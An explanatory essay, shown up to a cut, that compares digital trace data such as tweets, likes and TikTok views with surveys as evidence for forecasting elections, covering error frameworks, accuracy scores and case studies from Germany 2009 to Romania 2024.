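# Digital trace data versus surveys as evidence for forecasting social outcomes

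## What surveys and digital traces are, and how forecasts from them are scored

Forecasting an election, a product's sales or a flu season requires evidence about what large numbers of people think and do. Surveys have been the usual source since modern polling began in the 1930s. A survey puts set questions to people chosen to represent a population, and a poll is a survey about politics or opinion. The web added a second source, digital trace data, which are records of behaviour that online systems or devices produce without anyone asking a question. Searches, posts, views and payments all leave such records. Traces are cheap, quick to collect and plentiful, while fewer people now agree to answer surveys, so researchers have spent well over a decade studying how far traces can replace surveys.

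Opinion divides roughly three ways. Some think traces can replace surveys, because online behaviour predicts outcomes about as well as interviews do and costs much less to collect. Others think surveys remain the standard, because forecasters who did not choose the people in their data cannot know whom the data represent. A third group wants to combine the two, using surveys to cover the people and questions that traces miss, and traces to add speed and detail.

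### Asking and recording

In *“Designed Data” and “Organic Data”*, Groves (2011), then director of the US Census Bureau and an early supporter of combining surveys with traces, called survey answers "designed" data because somebody has a use in mind for them before asking the first question. Traces are "organic" data. For example, a shop's scanner records purchases in the course of business, and an analyst later uses those records to answer a question the scanner wasn't built for. The standard academic definition, which *The Hermeneutics of Trace Data* (Crowston, Osterlund and colleagues, 2016) quotes from earlier work, adds that traces are events, not summaries, and that they run over time. A log of 41 searches with a time beside each is a set of events, while the statement "I look up the news most days" is a summary.

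The main kinds differ in what the system counts.

| Kind of trace | What the system records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search volume | How often people enter a term | Google searches about flu, as a sign of an epidemic |
| Mentions | Posts that name a person, product or topic | Tweets about the US president in a given week |
| Reactions | Likes, shares, follows | Likes on a candidate's post |
| Page views | How often people open a page | Views of Wikipedia's article on influenza |
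| Payments | Purchases and transfers | A supermarket's scanner records for one brand |
| Telemetry | Usage records that a software provider collects from its own product | The number of accounts that used a chatbot on a given day |

Mentions, reactions and views are engagement signals, which count attention or reaction on a platform. Payments and telemetry are usually closer to what a forecaster of sales or adoption wants to know.

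The important difference between surveys is how they recruit respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The pollster selects people from a list that includes nearly everyone, as Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) explains. An opt-in poll takes volunteers, often through advertisements or reward sites. Opt-in polls therefore share a weakness with digital traces, because people select themselves into both. Traces can also be collected in a more survey-like way. *When survey science met web tracking* (Bosch Jover and Revilla, 2022) studies "metered" data, which come from participants who agree to install a tracker on their own devices. How a source selects people is separate from whether it asks them questions, so a source can be strong on one and weak on the other.

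A clear advantage of digital traces is that people mostly behave without a researcher in mind. Their behaviour is not necessarily candid, though, because people who post have an audience. *Nonreactive*, a section of the sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, warns that people still want to look good online.

### Two families of error

In the 1940s, survey researchers began developing the total survey error framework, a common scheme for everything that can go wrong in a survey. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* summarizes its basic division as one between whom you talk to and what you learn from them. Representation error arises when the people in the data differ from the population of interest. Measurement error arises when the recorded answer or act differs from what one wants to know. Eliminating one kind of error does not correct the other.

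Estimates from both surveys and digital traces can have bias, which shifts every repetition of the study in the same direction, and variance, which scatters the repetitions at random. A method with no bias whose results scatter with a standard deviation of 4 points has a typical (root mean square) error of 4. A method with a bias of 1 point and a scatter of 2 has a typical error of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, so it is more accurate despite its bias. More data reduces only variance, so a count of ten million posts has almost no random scatter, and nearly all of its error is bias.

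The "margin of error" that pollsters publish covers only the error due to chance in drawing a random sample. For a share p and a sample of n people, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3 points for 1,000 people and an even split. Pew Research Center estimates that the real margin is about twice the published one, because some people had no chance of being selected, some refuse, and some misunderstand the question or misreport their views.

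*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) applies this scheme to online traces. It keeps the division between representation and measurement and adds types of error that surveys do not have. Its running example is presidential approval, which a researcher can try to measure with a poll or with tweets.

In its presidential approval poll, Gallup asks people whether they approve or disapprove of how the president is handling the job. The wording has hardly changed since Gallup introduced it, and it names the construct (the abstract thing under study) directly. Some respondents will still misstate their views, and staff can make mistakes in coding the answers. Errors also arise in representation. The pollster starts from a target population, such as all adults, and finds a list that approximates it, such as telephone numbers. People missing from the list cause coverage error. The random draw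 adds sampling error, and refusals add nonresponse error. Finally, the pollster weights the answers, counting under-represented groups more heavily, and a poor choice of weights adds another error.

It is harder to know what the tweet count measures than what a survey measures. Nobody asked these users about the president's job performance, so the researcher has to decide that a favourable tweet amounts to approval, when it may be about the president's family or golf. Choosing Twitter adds two more errors. Its users are not the electorate, which is the counterpart of coverage error in a survey. The platform also shapes what they post, through length limits, trending lists and a sense of which opinions are welcome there. Bit by Bit's *Algorithmically confounded* argues that behaviour in these systems is not "naturally occurring", because engineers build them to induce clicks and posts.

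Next the researcher collects tweets with a keyword. "Trump" also matches tweets about Melania Trump or trump cards, and it misses tweets that use only "the president" or a nickname. The researcher can remove irrelevant tweets later, but can recover missed ones only by collecting the data again. If teenagers favour the nickname, the query also underrepresents them, which turns a measurement error into a representation error. Software then labels each tweet as positive or negative, often using a word list that lacks the platform's slang, and other software tries to remove bots and spam.

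The researcher then has to combine the remaining posts into one number, a step with no real equivalent in a poll, where each person answers once. Suppose one account posts fifty hostile tweets and fifty accounts post one friendly tweet each. Approval is 50 percent if the researcher counts tweets, but 98 percent if they count accounts. Sen and colleagues note that several well-known studies treated each tweet as if it came from a separate person, which gives the most weight to whoever posts most. Finally, the researcher may reweight by age, sex or region, as a pollster would, but usually has to guess those traits from names, photographs or writing style.

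Even that is impossible with some traces. Wikipedia publishes how often people open an article but nothing about who they are, so twenty visits by one reader look the same as single visits by twenty readers. TED-On is a checklist of where a tweet count can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how large the errors are. Researchers can learn that only by comparing the estimates with known outcomes.

### Scoring an estimate against the outcome

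A forecast estimates something that has not happened yet, while a nowcast estimates something that has happened but that nobody has reported yet. McIver and Brownstein (2014), a case study in *TED-On*, used views of 32 Wikipedia articles to nowcast the level of flu-like illness in the United States, which health authorities otherwise compile from doctors' reports. Most election pollsters ask people how they would vote if the election were today, so their polls measure current voting intentions, but readers use them as forecasts.

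The plainest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |estimate − outcome|

Polls in the last week before the 2015 British election put the Conservatives at 33.2 percent, and the party won 37.8. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, score that as an absolute error of 4.6 points. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of such errors over many parties and elections. The signed error keeps the plus or minus sign, so its average shows whether polls tend to miss in one direction. Two polls that miss by 3 points in opposite directions have an MAE of 3 points and an average signed error of zero.

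Studies of traces often report R-squared instead. It measures how closely outcomes follow a line fitted through the data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average outcome)

A value of 1 means that every outcome lies on the line, and 0 means that the line does no better than the average. But the line can lie far from the raw estimates. Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson show this with two simulated sets of 51 polls and votes in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*.

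| Simulated relation | R² | MAE of the raw polls |
|---|---|---|
| Vote = 0.8 × poll, with little noise | 0.97 | 8.55 points |
| Vote = poll, with more noise | 0.93 | 3.62 points |

In the first set, a poll of 50 goes with a vote of about 40. The relation is tight, so R-squared is high, but anyone who took a poll of 50 at face value would overestimate the vote by about 10 points. A forecaster who knew the ratio was 0.8 could multiply by it, and Wlezien and colleagues grant that for pure forecasting the fit matters more than how closely the raw polls match the vote. But the forecaster has to estimate the ratio from earlier elections, and it has to hold in the next one. Forecasts from traces depend on this assumption more than forecasts from polls do, because a number of searches or likes is not a percentage of votes and the forecaster has to estimate how to convert one into the other.

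R-squared also depends on how widely the outcomes vary. At an R-squared of 0.95, the typical miss is √0.05, or about 22 percent, of the outcomes' standard deviation. If vote shares have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical miss is about 4.5 points, enough to get a close race wrong. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the typical miss is about 1.1 points.

A small error doesn't by itself show that a forecasting method is useful. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, bases evaluation on testing a method against reasonable alternatives. The simplest alternative is a baseline such as last period's value or "the incumbent wins". If unemployment typically moves by 0.1 percentage points a month, the rule "same as last month" has an MAE of 0.1. A search-based nowcast with the same MAE is no improvement on that rule, even if its R-squared is high. Similarly, where incumbents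 win 90 percent of races, a method that picks 85 percent of winners is less accurate than always picking the incumbent.

The test must also use cases that played no part in building the model. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* treats this kind of out-of-sample test as the only reliable guide to how a model will do on new data. The flu model had 35 predictors, and a linear regression with that many predictors and an intercept can normally fit 36 weeks of data exactly, whatever the predictors are. A longer record reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Future information can also slip into a test unnoticed. Researchers who study past campaigns often fill in days without a poll by averaging the polls before and after. That is fine for history, as Wlezien and colleagues point out, but a forecaster on the day would not have had the later poll.

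### Two scales for the same miss

Even correct error figures mislead when they are on different scales. Suppose a poll gives two candidates 52 and 48 percent and the result is 50 to 50. The poll missed each candidate's share by 2 points. It also showed a lead of 4 points where there was none, so its error on the margin is 4:

|(52 − 48) − (50 − 50)| = 4

Polling error is commonly measured on either a candidate's share of the vote or the margin between candidates. With two candidates whose shares add up to 100, the error on the margin is always twice the error on the share. Jennings and Wlezien report a mean absolute error of 2.1 points on the share for national elections from 1942 to 2017. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.3 points on the margin for American polls in 2024. That is about 1.7 points on the share, which is lower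 than the Jennings and Wlezien figure. The comparison is still rough, because Jennings and Wlezien averaged the final week's polls before scoring them, which cancels some random error, and included small parties, whose shares are easier to estimate.

Halving the error on the margin only approximates the error on each candidate's share when polls include undecided voters. In 2024 polls missed the Democratic share by an average of 1.6 points and the Republican share by 2.9, so the error on the margin came mostly from the Republican share.

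Counting correct winners avoids the problem of scale but creates a worse one, because the result depends on how close the race is. An almost exact poll can name the wrong winner in a close race, and nearly any method will name the right one in a lopsided race. According to Pasek and colleagues, national presidential polls in 2024 missed the margin by 2.6 points on average, and only 30 percent had the right candidate ahead, with ties counting as half. Polls for governor missed by 5.0 points, but had the right leader 96 percent of the time.

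## The case for forecasting elections from online activity alone

Forecasters who would replace polls with online traces point first to practical advantages. *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2011) lists several. Most posts were free to collect at the time, and collecting them avoided the days needed to plan and carry out a poll. People post as events happen, so a forecaster can measure opinion again at almost any interval. They also choose their own topics and words, while a poll covers only the questions the pollster thought to ask.

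These advantages matter most where polls are scarce. The United States elects all 435 members of the House of Representatives every two years, and few of those races attract much polling. *More Tweets, More Votes* (DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues, 2013) proposes tweets as a source of data for such races. It adds that researchers can collect traces from a past week long after it has ended, which they cannot do with a poll. Traces may also show what people hide from interviewers. Few respondents will say that they reject a candidate for being Black, but DiGrazia and colleagues cite research finding that Barack Obama did worse in 2008, relative to John Kerry in 2004, in areas with more Google searches for racial slurs.

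Online activity may also reflect enthusiasm, which a basic voting-intention question misses because it counts lukewarm and devoted supporters equally. Devoted supporters post more, and may also be more likely to vote and to persuade friends.

Tumasjan and colleagues accept that people who post about politics don't resemble the electorate, and that only a representative sample gives representative results. But they argue that tweets work less like a survey than like a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Traders don't resemble the electorate either, but market prices have forecast elections well because they pool what many people know. Twitter users likewise pass on news and comment on what others think. Follower counts and retweets take the place of prices, giving more weight to information that people find valuable.

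The analogy between Twitter and prediction markets is weak on incentives, because Twitter users don't lose money when they are wrong, as traders do. Tumasjan and colleagues reply that markets with play money have predicted as well as markets with real money, so a place in a public ranking may be incentive enough. But play-money traders rise in a ranking by being right, while Twitter users get retweets for anything that people want to pass on.

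Counting mentions treats hostile tweets the same as friendly ones, so it is unclear why such a count should track votes. DiGrazia and colleagues suggest that people tend to use a word more when they associate it with something good, and that opponents mostly attack candidates who look strong enough to win. If the second explanation is right, mentions measure prominence, which often but not always accompanies support.

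### The German election of 2009

The study that made this idea famous concerned Germany's federal election of 27 September 2009. Tumasjan and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September that named one of the six parties in parliament or one of their prominent politicians. They based the forecast only on party names, dividing the number of tweets that mentioned each party by the total for all six. They then compared the result with each party's share of the votes cast for the six. They also used software to score the emotional tone of the tweets, but did not use those scores in the forecast.

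| Party | Tweets naming it | Share of mentions (%) | Share of vote (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 30,886 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| CSU (their Bavarian sister party) | 5,748 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 27,356 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 2.2 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 17,737 | 17.3 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| Die Linke (Socialists) | 12,689 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| Greens | 8,250 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 3.3 |

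The mean absolute error was 1.65 points. Six polling institutes that published polls in the same weeks had errors of 1.1 to 1.7 points, so the tweets did about as well as the least accurate of them. The tweets also did better than assuming each party would repeat its 2005 share, which would have given an average error of about 4 points, mainly because the SPD's vote collapsed.

The result is surprising given who was posting. About 14,000 accounts wrote the tweets that named a party, and 4 percent of those accounts wrote more than 40 percent of the tweets. Accounts with "CDU" or "SPD" in their names mentioned their own party in more than 80 percent of their messages. In a survey of German Twitter users two months after the election, 64 percent were men and the typical age was about 31. Tumasjan and colleagues conclude that individual biases cancelled out. The match may instead have been partly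 luck, and a single election with six parties is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### The Pirate Party and the choice of dates

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the analysis with tweets they had collected themselves. They found 178,825 mentions in the same five weeks, compared with 102,666 in the original study. Their error for the same six parties was 1.51 percentage points, slightly lower than the original. They then changed two of the analytical choices behind that figure.

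The forecast's accuracy depended on which parties were counted. The Pirate Party was new, had a large following on blogs, forums and Twitter, and was on the ballot in 2009. When Jungherr and colleagues included it, it had 34.8 percent of all mentions, compared with the CDU's 18.6 percent. It won only 2.1 percent of the votes cast for the seven parties, and the mean absolute error rose to more than 9 points.

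The second was the dates. The original count stopped on a Saturday eight days before the election, and the paper didn't explain why. Jungherr and colleagues recalculated the error for other periods, again leaving out the Pirates.

| Tweets counted | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 19 September (the original dates) | 1.51 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 |
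| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 |
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |

Some of this is expected, since a shorter period has fewer tweets and therefore more random error. But that can't explain the last row, where extending the period to election day added the most recent tweets and the error still grew to 2.13 points, worse than any of the six polls.

In their reply, *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates*, the original team of Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2011) maintain that their data and analysis support their conclusions well. Gayo-Avello (2012), a critic, finds the reply unconvincing in his survey of the field, *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*. According to him, the team also retreated, saying that tweets should complement polls and that the forecast had not been their main finding. The charge of retreat is a little unfair, because the 2011 journal version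 of the study already said that Twitter may complement polls, although it also asked whether tweets could be an acceptable alternative to surveys.

The objection about the Pirate Party still holds, but in a narrower form. Critics argued that the original team had no stated rule for choosing parties and had probably relied on polls to dismiss the Pirates, which would make the method dependent on the polls it was meant to rival. But all six parties in the study already had seats in parliament, so a forecaster could have chosen them by that rule before the election, without looking at a poll. However, the rule excludes every newcomer, and forecasters would most want a source other than polls for newcomers. Without the rule, the method can't distinguish a party with many voters from a party with many fans online.

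The objection about dates also still holds, but it is less serious, because the error stayed between about 1.5 and 2.2 points for any period of ten days or more.

The reanalysis also compared the two teams' counts of mentions of the same parties over the same weeks. The parties' shares differed by an average of 2.18 points between the two collections, and the Greens had 8.0 percent of mentions in one and 14.2 percent in the other. Each collection was closer to the election result than to the other collection. If the method of gathering tweets can change the estimate that much, an error of 1.65 points was probably partly due to chance.

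The original finding holds only for established parties in one election, where their shares of mentions were close to their shares of votes. The team published its comparison after the result was known and had not committed in advance to a list of parties or a set of dates.

### American House races

DiGrazia and colleagues moved from one national election to hundreds of local ones. From a random sample of about a tenth of all tweets, they kept the 542,969 that named a Republican or Democratic candidate for the House in roughly the three months before the elections of 2010 and 2012. They dropped districts where only one of the two parties was running, which left 795 races. For each race they calculated

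tweet share = 100 × R / (R + D)

where R and D are the numbers of tweets that name the Republican and the Democrat. They then compared it with the Republican's share of the two-party vote. In 2010 the line that fitted best was

vote share = 37.0 + 0.268 × tweet share

The expected vote share was about 50 percent for a Republican with half of the tweets and about 53 percent for one with 60 percent of them. The R-squared was 0.26, so tweet share accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results. The 2012 slope was almost the same, at 0.288.

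A candidate can be prominent on Twitter because they already hold the seat, and incumbents usually win. DiGrazia and colleagues therefore added controls for 2010: whether the Republican was the incumbent, John McCain's share of the district's presidential vote in 2008, how often CNN mentioned each candidate, and the district's age, race, sex, education and income. The slope on tweet share fell from 0.268 to 0.022. With everything else equal, having all of the tweets rather than none was associated with 2.2 more points of the vote, while being the incumbent was associated with 11 more. They could not add these controls for 2012, because states had redrawn the districts and the matching data did not yet exist.

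The remaining effect was statistically significant, and it held when the researchers counted users instead of tweets (with a slope of 0.027), so a few prolific accounts don't explain it. But the effect is small. The full model had an R-squared of 0.92, and most of that must come from incumbency and the district's partisanship, which are free to look up.

The study became known for a much larger claim, made by co-author Fabio Rojas in *The Washington Post*, that the Twitter data had predicted the winner in 404 of the 406 races of 2010. Nagler (2013), in *No, You Can't Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares*, pointed out that the study's own graph contradicts this. Many Republicans with more than half of the tweets lost, and many with less than half won. Nagler guessed that the figure came from the full model, scored on the same races used to fit it, and doubted that even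 this model could have done so well. Most House winners are easy to predict anyway, because incumbents usually win. According to Roll Call's *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* (2013), their re-election rate had exceeded 90 percent in 19 of the previous 23 elections.

DiGrazia and colleagues fitted their equations to known results, so none of this was forecasting yet. Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, trained a model on tweets about the 2010 House candidates, released the code, and published daily forecasts before the 2012 election. The model predicted each race from the two-word phrases in tweets about it, using a set of machine-learning algorithms to identify which phrases had gone with a Democratic or a Republican win. The baseline prediction was that the party holding the seat would keep it.

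| Election | Party holding the seat | Races | Model right (%) | Incumbent rule right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Democrats | 200 | 86 | 69 |
| 2010 | Republicans | 113 | 99 | 98 |
| 2012 | Democrats | 159 | 85 | 90 |
| 2012 | Republicans | 189 | 90 | 91 |

In 2010 the model easily beat the baseline in seats that Democrats held. In 2012 it did worse than the baseline in both groups, and it correctly predicted two-thirds of the 21 new districts without an incumbent. The 2010 results were misleading even though they came from an out-of-sample test, because the test races came from the same election as the training races. Democrats did terribly that year, and the model could learn which phrases accompanied their defeats. Two years later those phrases no longer predicted results in the same way. Huberty found that the model's basic rule, "the incumbent wins", still worked, but its adjustments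 to that rule did not.

Huberty also tested the tweet share that DiGrazia and colleagues had used, alongside the party's previous vote in the district. Adding tweet share raised the R-squared from 0.70 to 0.71 and reduced the typical error from 9.3 points to 9.2. Among races in which both candidates finished between 45 and 55 percent, the equation correctly predicted 63 percent of winners in 2010, the year it was fitted to, and 53 percent in 2012. Guessing would get about half of them right. The two studies gathered tweets differently, so this is not an exact replication, but in both, tweet share lost most of its effect once the researchers accounted for how the district usually votes. A simple measure of positive and negative words did little better, predicting 65 percent of the close races correctly.

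In *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, Gayo-Avello (2012) judged that claims about Twitter's ability to predict elections were exaggerated. Huberty (2015) concluded in *Can we vote with our tweet?* that every known method based on social media had failed when used to forecast an election that had not yet happened.

### Facebook likes

Results from Facebook look better at first. In *Forecasting 2014 Congressional Elections Using Facebook Metrics*, MacWilliams studied seven closely fought US Senate races from 2012. The model used the number of fans each candidate's page had, the number of people interacting with the page, and "fundamentals", the background conditions that political scientists use in national forecasts. In five of the last eight weeks of the campaign, its forecasts were closer to the final results than polling averages were.

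That is thin evidence, because if two methods are equally good, each has about a 36 percent chance of winning at least five weeks out of eight, as in coin tosses. The eight weeks were also not separate trials, because each week's forecast was for the same seven results. In its summary of the study, the American Political Science Association asks whether the finding was a "flash in the 2012 pan".

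The follow-up is more persuasive because it used a different election. MacWilliams (2015) applied the method to 16 close Senate races in 2014 and reported that it was more accurate than five of six other major forecasting models. But this doesn't show how much the likes contributed, which would require comparing the full model with the fundamentals alone, as Huberty did with previous vote and tweets. Until such a comparison shows that the likes improve accuracy, the Senate forecasts support combining traces with other evidence more than using traces alone.

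In *The Role of Social Media*, Vepsäläinen, Li and Suomi (2024) found that candidates with more Facebook likes and more Twitter followers tended to do better in Finland's 2019 parliamentary election. The strength of the link depended on the candidate's political experience. A forecaster would therefore need to use earlier elections to estimate separate conversions from likes to votes for newcomers and established politicians.

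### Retweets and the 2020 presidential election

In the most recent and by far the largest of these studies, *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 543 million retweets and quote tweets on the 2020 US presidential election. They looked at which news sources people shared rather than counting mentions of candidates. They rated media outlets from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right), gave each user the average rating of the outlets the user had retweeted, and assigned users to states by their profile locations.

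Their simplest measure is the number of left-leaning users in a state divided by the number of right-leaning ones. Across the 50 states, this ratio had a correlation of 0.84 with Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump. To predict each state's winner from the ratio, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated Biden's states from Trump's, which was 2.88 left-leaning users for each right-leaning one. With that cut-off they classified 46 states correctly and missed Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and New Hampshire, all of which Biden won.

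A forecaster in October 2020 could not have known that cut-off. Left-leaning users outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one in the whole data set, but Biden won nationally by fewer than 5 points. The natural cut-off, a ratio of 1, would have treated a state with equal numbers on both sides as tied and ignored this skew. The researchers needed the election result to learn how far to correct for it.

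They also built a more detailed model from combinations of user and outlet, such as extreme-right users retweeting extreme-right media. They started with 30 combinations, repeatedly fitted the model to random selections of states, and kept the seven that were most often useful. Fitted to 38 states, the final model had an R-squared of 0.83. It predicted the right winner in 47 of the 50 states, missing Michigan, Nevada and Arizona, where the margin was less than 3 points. When they tested the procedure on states left out of the fitting, the R-squared averaged 0.45. That is well above what they got after randomly shuffling the results among the states, so the model does have predictive power, but much less than the 0.83 suggests.

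The study fits a known result rather than predicting one. Its tweets run until February 2021, three months after the vote, and Li and colleagues used the results both to fit the equation and to choose which states to keep, excluding the ten with the most lopsided outcomes. The left-out states are a fair check against overfitting within 2020, but they provide little evidence about 2024, for the same reason that Huberty's left-out races in 2010 provided little evidence about 2012. Li and colleagues describe the link as correlational and leave predictive models to future work.

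A useful baseline for the 47 states is the result of the previous election. Only five states changed sides between 2016 and 2020, so a forecaster who assumed after the 2016 election that every state would vote the same way in 2020 would have been right in 45.

### Romania in 2024, and the candidates who lost

The best-known example for supporters of trace data is Romania's 2024 presidential election. Most polls before the first round on 24 November put Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, in single digits, but he came first with 22.9 percent. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, took 19.2 percent and narrowly beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, who had generally led the polls. Georgescu had campaigned mostly on TikTok, where videos promoting him spread widely in the last weeks, so anyone watching the platform had a warning that was missing from the polls.

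Much of that activity was organised. On 4 December the Romanian president declassified intelligence documents that described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts, many of which had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. The documents also reported about $381,000 in payments to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. They suggested that a foreign state was involved, but contained little public proof of who had directed the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The authorities barred Georgescu from running in the May 2025 repeat, so his support was never tested in a second vote.

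TikTok can still be useful evidence despite the manipulation. Even if the accounts were coordinated, more than two million people voted for Georgescu, and a paid campaign can win real votes. But manipulation makes it harder to convert views into votes, because the forecaster has to guess how many viewers were real and how many of those were persuaded. Before the election, a forecaster who saw that Georgescu was popular on TikTok had no established rule for turning his views into a vote share, which was 23 percent.

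The larger problem is that people picked this case because of how it ended. Suppose that over several elections 100 outsiders build a large online following, and 5 of them do far better than the polls suggested. An analyst who looks back at only those 5 finds a large following every time, so the signal seems perfect. But a forecaster before the vote sees all 100 and can't tell which 5 will surge, so a large following means only a 5 percent chance of surging. Judging the signal requires counting the candidates with large followings who didn't surge, and they rarely make the news.

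Online followings and mentions do not always translate into votes. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, the nationalist party leader George Simion finished fourth with about 14 percent, despite having a larger TikTok following than Călin Georgescu, who came first. In Germany's 2009 federal election, the Pirate Party received about a third of all party mentions on Twitter but only 2 percent of the vote.

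Published research has a similar bias. All the studies available when Gayo-Avello reviewed the field in 2012 had made their predictions after the elections were over, and researchers seldom published failures. Gayo-Avello did publish one. He applied the simple methods then in use to tweets from the 2008 US presidential campaign, and they predicted that Obama would win every state, including Texas.

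A fair count requires choosing the measure of online activity in advance and including every candidate, regardless of the result. The House studies come closest because they cover the winners and losers of nearly all contested races in a given year. They are also the studies in which tweets added least to forecasts based on incumbency and past votes.

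## The case for keeping surveys as the standard

Defenders of surveys argue that forecasters need to know which population the data represent and what question people were answering. Surveys are designed to provide this information, which digital traces usually lack. Survey errors have also been mostly modest over more than 80 years of elections, while digital traces have a shorter and worse record. The argument based on survey design has weakened as fewer people agree to answer polls, so the case for surveys now depends more on their forecasting record.

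### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The best-known failure of a very large sample is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election. The American weekly magazine had picked the winner of every presidential election since 1916 by mailing mock ballots to huge numbers of people. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registrations, and about 2.4 million came back. The returned ballots gave the Republican, Alf Landon, 57 percent of the two-party vote and President Franklin Roosevelt 43 percent. Roosevelt won with about 62 percent, so the magazine underestimated his share by 19 points.

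A random sample of 2.4 million people has a margin of error of about 0.06 points. The Literary Digest's 1936 poll received about that many ballots, but its error was some 300 times larger, and more ballots of the same kind would not have reduced it. Its mailing list favoured people with telephones and cars, who during the Depression were richer and more Republican than the electorate. Refusals added to the error. The political scientist Peverill Squire later analysed a 1937 Gallup survey that had asked people about the magazine's ballot. He found that even those who received one had favoured Roosevelt, but Landon's supporters were more likely to send it back.

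The pollster George Gallup correctly forecast Roosevelt's win from a far smaller sample. He also predicted the *Digest*'s wrong result to within about a point by polling a few thousand people from similar lists. But his own poll underestimated Roosevelt by nearly 7 points, and he filled quotas for social groups instead of drawing a probability sample. The episode is good evidence for controlling who is in the data, but it provides little evidence about whether that requires random selection.

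### A known population and a known question

The same distinction matters for polls today. The *Victorian state poll* (2026) by AFR, RedBridge Group and Accent Research questioned 1,008 voters in the Australian state of Victoria in October 2026. The pollsters recruited them from online panels, filled quotas for age, gender, location, education and vote at the previous federal election, and then weighted the answers. Unequal weights make a sample less precise. The pollsters estimated that weighting reduced the effective sample size by 23 percent, to about 775, which raised the margin of error from 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points.

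These respondents had volunteered for a panel, so nobody knew each voter's chance of selection. The strict claim that surveys have a known population is therefore false for many current polls. A weaker version still holds, because the pollsters could ask each respondent's age, education and past vote, and compare the answers with known figures for the whole electorate.

An analyst who counts tweets usually has to guess those traits. In his study of the 2008 US election, Gayo-Avello instead matched users' names and counties to public records, which gave him the ages of about 2,500 people. Weighting their tweets by each age group's turnout in 2004 cut his error from 13.1 points to 11.6. That was still about twice the error from assuming that each state would repeat its 2004 result.

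Gayo-Avello also measured how inaccurate software can be at inferring people's votes from their tweets. On election day in 2008, a website called TwitVote asked Twitter users to post how they had voted, so he could compare their stated votes with guesses based on their earlier tweets. One method used a list of positive and negative words. Of the users it labelled as Barack Obama's voters, 88.8 percent said they had voted for him, but only 17.7 percent of those it labelled as John McCain's voters said they had voted for McCain.

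Both figures are close to chance. Nearly 86 percent of TwitVote users backed Obama, so about 86 percent of random Obama labels and 14 percent of random McCain labels would have been correct. Counting mentions did worse than random labels for both candidates. Pollsters don't have to infer votes from tweets because they ask people directly how they will vote, although some respondents will change their minds or stay at home.

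### The polling record

Jennings and Wlezien collected 30,916 national polls from 351 elections held in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They averaged the polls for each day and compared each average with the election result. The mean absolute error was close to 4 points per party between 200 and 150 days before an election. It fell to about 3 points at 50 days and to just under 2 the day before the vote.

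Polls from the final week before 220 elections in 32 countries had an average error of 2.1 points. The average has barely changed over time. It was 2.1 in both the 1940s and 1950s and the 1960s and 1970s, and has been 2.0 since 2000. In 11 countries with regular polling since 1977, errors fell.

The steady average error is impressive because polling became much harder. Twenty years before the study, more than a third of the people American telephone pollsters tried to reach took part, but by the time of the study only about 9 percent did. If low response alone made polls inaccurate, errors should have grown. Jennings and Wlezien infer that pollsters adapted, mainly through weighting. Tudor (2023), in a doctoral thesis, interprets a similar finding less favorably, as a sign that decades of better methods have not notably improved average accuracy.

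Polling error also varies with the type of election and the size of the party. In final-week polls, the average error was 2.7 points for presidential elections and 1.8 for legislative ones. Within legislative elections, it was 2.3 points for parties with at least a fifth of the vote and 1.3 for smaller ones, so polls were less accurate for the parties that compete to govern.

Random sampling explains less than half of the error in election polls. In 16 countries where Jennings and Wlezien knew the sample sizes, it should have produced an average miss of 0.7 points, but the actual miss was 1.8. The rest must come from errors that the published margin of error leaves out, such as those caused by refusals, late changes of mind and wrong guesses about who will vote.

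Individual polls do somewhat worse than daily or weekly averages. *The quality of opinion polling in parliamentary elections* cites a separate count by Puleston of 31,310 polls from 473 elections, in which the average error was 2.5 points in the last seven days before an election. According to *Just a Difficult Election to Poll* (2020), polls tend to miss by more where parties' vote shares have changed a lot since the previous election. The simplest baseline, the previous election's result, also does worst in those elections.

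### The record of traces

Gayo-Avello's meta-analysis, whose journal version appeared in 2013, covered 16 attempts to predict elections from Twitter. About half succeeded, which is close to what coin tosses would achieve, since most of the races had only two serious contenders. Six of the attempts came from American races in 2010, to which he and two colleagues had applied both mention counts and word lists. Each method correctly predicted three of the six winners, and the two methods disagreed in four races. In Kentucky, the mention count predicted the right winner but missed the candidates' shares by almost 40 points.

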